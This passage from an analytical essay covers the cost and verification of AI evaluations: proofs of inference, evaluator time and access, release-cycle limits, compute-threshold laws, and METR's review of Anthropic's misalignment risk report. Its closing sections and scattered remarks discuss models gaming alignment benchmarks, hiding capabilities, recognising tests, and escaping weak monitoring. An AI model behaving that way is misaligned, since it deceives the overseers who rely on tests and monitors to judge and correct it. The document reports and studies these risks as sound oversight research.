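Proofs have nevertheless become much faster. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image network. The table gives Solberg's comparison of newer systems. Each proof by Anthropic's FlashProve normally checks only one token after a 1,024-token passage. Time per active parameter and token, in trillionths of a second, allows a rough comparison of systems run on models of different sizes.

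| System | Model | Tokens | Proving time | Trillionths of a second per active parameter and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 2,048 | 803 seconds | 30.2 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 16.2 billion active | 24 × 1,024 | 223 seconds | 0.56 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | 0.69 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 397.5 seconds | 0.75 |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 3.3 billion active | 4,096 | 84.7 seconds | 6.27 |

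Better chips account for part of the improvement since zkLLM. Sable also proves less, because it does not hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so for now Sable is suitable only for open-weight models.

Proving a reply still takes far more computation than producing it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running Qwen2.5-32B in Sable's own software, and about 90 times as long as running it on a well-optimised 8-bit server. A proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. At FlashProve's overhead, proving a random 1% of replies would add 70–95% to the total cost of serving, while recomputing the same 1% would add less than half a percent.

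Proving time can grow more slowly than model size. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proves how well a model scores on text chosen by an auditor, a model with 104 times as many parameters took 8.3 times as long to prove (130.6 seconds rather than 15.7, for 512 tokens). Attention accounts for much of the work in smaller models, and that work depends more on text length and the number of attention heads than on the parameter count. A long text therefore takes longer to prove than the same number of tokens split into shorter texts. Sable took 1.57 times as long for one sequence of 16,384 tokens as for four sequences of 4,096.

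The time needed to commit to a model grows in proportion to its total size, and the developer has to make a new commitment for every version. At *zkLLMPoT*'s rate of 124–142 seconds per billion parameters, committing to Kimi K3 would take four to five days on one chip. FlashProve took 39 minutes to commit to a 400-billion-parameter model, and at that rate Kimi K3 would take about four and a half hours. Neither delay is a serious obstacle for a developer that releases a version every two months.

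These systems' proofs also apply only to an integer version of the model, whose outputs can differ from the original's. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B gives a different most probable token from the 16-bit original at 13.7% of positions, and FlashProve's model differs from its original at 6.8% or 9.4% of positions, depending on the text. A developer that wants to offer proofs must therefore serve the integer version, and evaluators must test that version too.

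### Cheaper cryptographic checks

Several systems save computation by checking only part of the work or by giving the client a larger role. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the activations and then reveals those along one path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds for a full proof. The lightweight proof was larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that its checks add about 1% to the provider's running time for a 13-billion-parameter model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of layers and has been run on models with up to 70 billion parameters. If a provider tampers with one of 80 layers and must prove eight chosen at random, it has a 10% chance of being caught on each reply.

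*Maverick* (2026) lets a client check matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation, without storing the matrices. The basic idea is to choose a secret random vector *r* and calculate *r*<sup>T</sup>*W* once for each weight matrix *W*. When the server claims that *Wx* = *y*, the client tests whether

$$r^{\mathsf{T}} y = (r^{\mathsf{T}} W)\,x$$

A wrong *y* almost always fails this test. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 20,000 multiplications instead of 100 million. For a version of Llama 4 with about 400 gigabytes of weights, the client stores 3.3 gigabytes and the server does no extra work. By comparison, FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove a single token from the same model. However, every client needs its own secret data and has to take part in the check, whereas anyone can verify a published proof later.

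Another option is trusted hardware, in which a secure area of the chip certifies which program it ran. This adds little overhead, but Xia and colleagues point out that users then have to trust the manufacturer and the design of the secure area.

### Linking the test to the service

The same kind of proof can cover the evaluation itself. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers publish benchmark results with proofs that a particular committed model produced them. If later replies carry proofs for the same commitment, a customer can confirm that they come from the tested parameters. At Sable's price, proving all 56 million tokens of one *GIM* evaluation would cost roughly $900 for a 32-billion-parameter model, so a developer could afford to prove a whole evaluation even if proving every customer's reply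 is too expensive.

A served model can have the same parameters as the tested one but run in a different configuration. A proof covers a given input, so the customer also needs to know whether that input included the system prompt used in the test. The scaffold and tools run outside the network, so a proof of inference does not cover them. FlashProve also does not check the random sampling of tokens, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short as a valid shorter one. Much of an agent's behaviour depends on software around the model, so even a perfect proof of every token would leave much of the tested configuration unchecked.

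## Staff, time and legal duties to test

Cheaper computation lowers the computing cost of testing a model, but not the cost of the human labour involved. A developer can also still release a model before anyone has had time to test it properly, and in many cases no law requires anyone to test it at all.

### What people still do

Calculating time horizons requires measuring how long each task takes a skilled person, and that takes many paid hours. METR's RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of AI research problems, has only seven tasks, but 61 experts spent 568 hours on them, in 71 attempts of eight hours each. For HCAST, a set of 189 mostly shorter tasks, METR recorded 563 attempts totalling more than 1,500 hours.

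Human timings are much more expensive for longer tasks. If three people each attempted 100 week-long tasks, they would need 12,000 hours, or $1.2 million at $100 an hour. Five agent runs per task might take 500 billion tokens, which would cost about half as much. An evaluator pays for the human timings once and can reuse them for later models, until the models solve nearly every task.

Models can now quickly reach the point where existing tests cannot set an upper bound on their capabilities. Before Claude Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set such a bound. To get one from tests alone, METR would have had to develop more hard tasks. Developing hard tests can take months. AISI spent five months preparing its hardest simulated network, and OpenAI, which releases a version every two months, would release two new models in that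 time.

Reading takes even more hours than timing. A million-token run contains roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At $100 an hour, the reading costs $5,000, while the run costs at most $15 on Kimi K3. The published logs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard contain 2.5 billion tokens, which would take one person about 60 years to read full-time. Even if nine tenths of the text is repetition, the rest would take about six years.

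So models do most of the reading. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking to grade the replies in its simulated deployments, and PaperBench uses o3-mini to grade replication attempts. Measured against expert graders, o3-mini had an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 would mean no missed items and no false alarms. That is good enough to compare agents, but not to count one-in-a-million failures, because even a much better grader would raise far more false alarms than there are real cases.

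AI has also begun to review conclusions. In one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of July, Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The review may well catch weak arguments, but a misaligned model's review of that risk would be unreliable.

Models are less dependable at choosing what to measure. On an open-ended research task, METR saw Mythos 5 choose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Designing an evaluation takes the same kind of judgement, and Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught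 the models to game them.

AI also speeds up model development. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). If AI doubles the speed of development but speeds up evaluation by less, testers fall further behind.

### How long outside evaluators get

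In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers of o3 less than a week for safety checks. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing. METR also tested o3 before release and noted that it did so in a relatively short time.

By 2026, outside testers were getting to see more, but the evidence on how much time they had is less encouraging. METR tested Mythos 5 through the same kind of interface that customers use, with a little extra information from Anthropic. It ran a minimal set of tasks, chosen to give a quick answer, and published its summary on the day of the release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR assessed all four companies in a four-week window.

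The largest change came on 15 October, when Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and a place to work (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) three weeks later. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

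Reviews of this depth tend to arrive late. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the automated-research section of a risk report from February. The corresponding review of the August report was published on 5 November and covers models as of 15 July. At OpenAI's release pace, one or two new versions would come out in each of those gaps. A late review can't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, though it can still improve how the company treats its next model.

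### When a run outlasts the release cycle

An evaluator with enough chips can run a thousand tests at once, but adding copies does not make one long run finish sooner, because each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it. It follows, as Noam Brown argues, that if an agent can work productively for longer than the time between two releases, nobody can observe its full working span before release unless the developer waits.

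Reading the results and fixing what they reveal makes the wait longer. If the longest run takes *T* days, reviewing it takes *R* days and the developer needs *k* rounds, then testing takes at least

$$k\,(T + R)$$

days. The table assumes a week of review per round. It leaves out the time needed to retrain the model between rounds.

| Longest run | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 9 days | 18 days |
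| 1 week | 14 days | 28 days |
| 30 days | 37 days | 74 days |
| 60 days | 67 days | 134 days |
| 90 days | 97 days | 194 days |

Calendar time does not yet limit most tests. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network took 42.6 hours, which fits easily into a two-month cycle. But if the longest useful run were two weeks now and doubled every five months, it would pass 60 days in less than a year.

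A developer has some ways around the problem. It can serve the model faster, at a higher price per token. It can start long runs on an earlier checkpoint and hope the results carry over to the final model. It can project from shorter runs, although that method has had little testing for dangerous capabilities. The most practical option may be to let customers' agents run only as long as the developer has tested, and raise the limit as longer tests finish. That would work for a hosted model, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the limit.

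Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a delay for a different reason, to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models improve the next generation of AI models. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for legislation built on this speed limit, risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, and a slower pace at the frontier.

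Ninety days would be enough for two rounds of 30-day runs, but not for one round of 90-day runs. The wait, as described, covers only the use of a model to build its successors, so a company could still sell the model on the first day. It would therefore only partly solve Brown's problem, but it would keep an untested model out of work where a hidden fault could spread to later models, and it would give evaluators a fixed period to plan around.

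Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei says it may grow. Two weeks is enough for one round of week-long runs but leaves no time to fix anything. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate us from AI that Anthropic can no longer stop, waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days. He thinks a company that believes it may be on track to destroy the world should delay whether or not its competitors do. Amodei writes that Anthropic can do more to move other companies towards safer practices when it leads, though he concedes that leading also accelerates the field. Häggström's argument and Amodei's both depend little on how long a test takes.

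Anthropic's other delay probably did more for testing. The company moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, and Amodei says this let it shift staff towards security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The severity of these issues is unstated, so the figure is a weak measure of risk, but it shows how much work had been held up by a shortage of staff rather than chips.

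### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The provider can contest this, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. Providers of models classified as posing systemic risk must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

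A voluntary code of practice, which companies sign to help show that they comply, deals more directly with what determines the cost of testing. Signatories promise to give their evaluation teams enough computation for long, parallel and repeated runs, and enough staff and engineering help to catch bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. They also promise to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The code does not set a number of tests or a token budget. A developer could stop its cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens and argue that this was adequate, although AISI's best time horizons were seven times as long at 50 million tokens.

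California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and, before releasing a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. In the summary, they must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but the law does not require them to use any. Amodei describes SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws, and argues that it is time for binding rules modelled on those for aviation, with mandatory technical testing.

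Congress had not enacted any such rules by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR Act would do the most to address Brown's problem, because a release would have to wait for a decision, however long the tests took.

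Anthropic also had its own draft bill, which leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden.

### How many models the thresholds cover

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in the institute's data estimated to exceed the higher American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many more models will follow.

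| Scenario | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

The median scenario assumes that the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. Known runs have probably grown more slowly since 2023, so the median forecast may be too high. But the forecast counts only notable models and treats all models built on one pre-training run as a single model, so a law that counted every released variant would cover many more models.

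A fixed threshold also covers more small companies over time, because training gets cheaper every year. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, training a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would cost about $10 million. Thorough testing, which Cottier estimates would cost millions of dollars a year, is a trivial expense for Anthropic but would take up a large share of the budget at a company whose model barely exceeds the threshold. Regulators can avoid this by raising the threshold, but then they miss models that reach dangerous capabilities with less training compute.

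### Whether training compute is still the right trigger

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, explains how legal thresholds based on training compute might miss capable models. Lawmakers chose training compute as a proxy for capability when developers improved models mainly by increasing it. Now a developer or user can also improve a model's performance by using more compute when running it. Ord cites an estimate that using ten times as much inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as increasing pre-training compute 3 to 10 times, though the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. A model below the threshold could then perform like one above it. A user with a few difficult tasks, such as someone seeking information about biological weapons, could afford the extra compute far more easily than a company serving millions of customers.

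DeepSeek-R1 is the usual example of a capable model below the European compute threshold. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, puts its training compute at about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold, although it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. He adds that agents can use far more compute at inference than was used to train the underlying model. This can be true of all customers' use combined, but it is very unlikely for a single task, because R1, with 37 billion active parameters, would have to process about 47 trillion tokens to match its own training compute.

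Ord describes a second route, in which the developer uses the inference compute inside the company. The developer runs a model for a long time on many problems and uses its best answers to train a successor that can give similar answers quickly. The developer can repeat this with each new model. The public might then know little about the most capable models, because they would be in use inside the company.

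Fernando Ruiloba Portilla tested the first route with public benchmark data in his August 2026 analysis for MIRI. MIRI has an interest in the answer because it has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. He found that models trained with more compute scored higher with the same number of inference tokens, and that extra tokens eventually stopped helping. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300.

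The post describes this trade as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Making a 10<sup>24</sup> model perform like a 10<sup>27</sup> one would take three such steps, or roughly 3,000 to 16,000 times as many tokens, depending on which factor is used. In these data, however, the scores level off first. Larger models also tended to gain more from each extra token on harder benchmarks, so small models have the most trouble catching up on the tasks where it would matter most.

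This weakens Ord's argument about deployed models but doesn't refute it. The benchmarks lean towards science and mathematics questions with checkable answers, the training figures are mostly estimates, and the analysis leaves out repeated sampling, which a patient misuser would probably use. Long agent tasks also differ from exam questions, since newer models in AISI's tests were often still improving at tens of millions of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla considers the evidence for Ord's second route circumstantial but harder to dismiss. Models have become smaller and cheaper to run, as a developer would want for generating training data, but it's impossible to tell from public data whether the loop is operating.

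There is still a good practical case for keeping the thresholds. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, and a regulator can check the figure against the chips used and the training time. Nobody can know a model's capabilities without testing it, so regulators could not apply a law that required testing only for dangerous models without testing the models first. Training compute only needs to identify models that deserve a closer look, which it can do despite being a rather poor measure of danger. The Commission can deal with cases like R1 by using its power to designate smaller models.

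The thresholds are much less suitable for deciding how thorough the tests should be. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest inference budget a customer can set, run dangerous-capability tests at that budget and log the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. Testing at the maximum budget is right because customers can use that budget from the first day. But when the maximum allows a run of several weeks, the tests also take weeks.

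### Public evaluators

Even a well-designed duty to test needs people outside the companies who can check the results. The UK's AI Security Institute is the largest public body doing this work. In 2025 it had an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 people, but they cover the whole AI Act, and only some evaluate models. Congress gave up to $10 million for 2024 to the American institute that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

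AISI's annual budget is less than Anthropic spends on compute in a day. The comparison is a little unfair because testing costs much less than training, and AISI's work on long agent runs shows how much a public body can do with a budget of this size. By a rough calculation, the headcount seems manageable too. If Epoch AI's median forecast is right, about 68 new models a year will cross 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP between 2027 and 2030. Assigning six people to each model for a month would take 34 full-time staff.

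Those 34 people would also need tasks that the newest models cannot already solve, which other people would have to write. They would need access to the models too, and because no British law entitles AISI to test a model before release, AISI depends on the companies' cooperation. Few people have the skills for this work, and developers with far larger budgets compete to hire them. More money would help AISI compete, but I would not expect it to produce experienced evaluators within one release cycle.

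### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 report is among the most detailed public arguments that a developer's models are safe enough, and METR's response is a good guide to how much current evidence can support. Anthropic makes eight claims about misalignment, the first being that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities. Others are that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop narrower kinds of misalignment from causing catastrophic harm. Anthropic also lists doubts, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

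Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, before METR's staff received their wider access, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was checking it.

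METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. It agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

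METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came later and drew on much wider access, reached a similar conclusion. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited must be made again for every stronger model, and it depends on evaluators being able to find those limits. In June, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic because its 38 tasks were no longer hard enough to settle the question.
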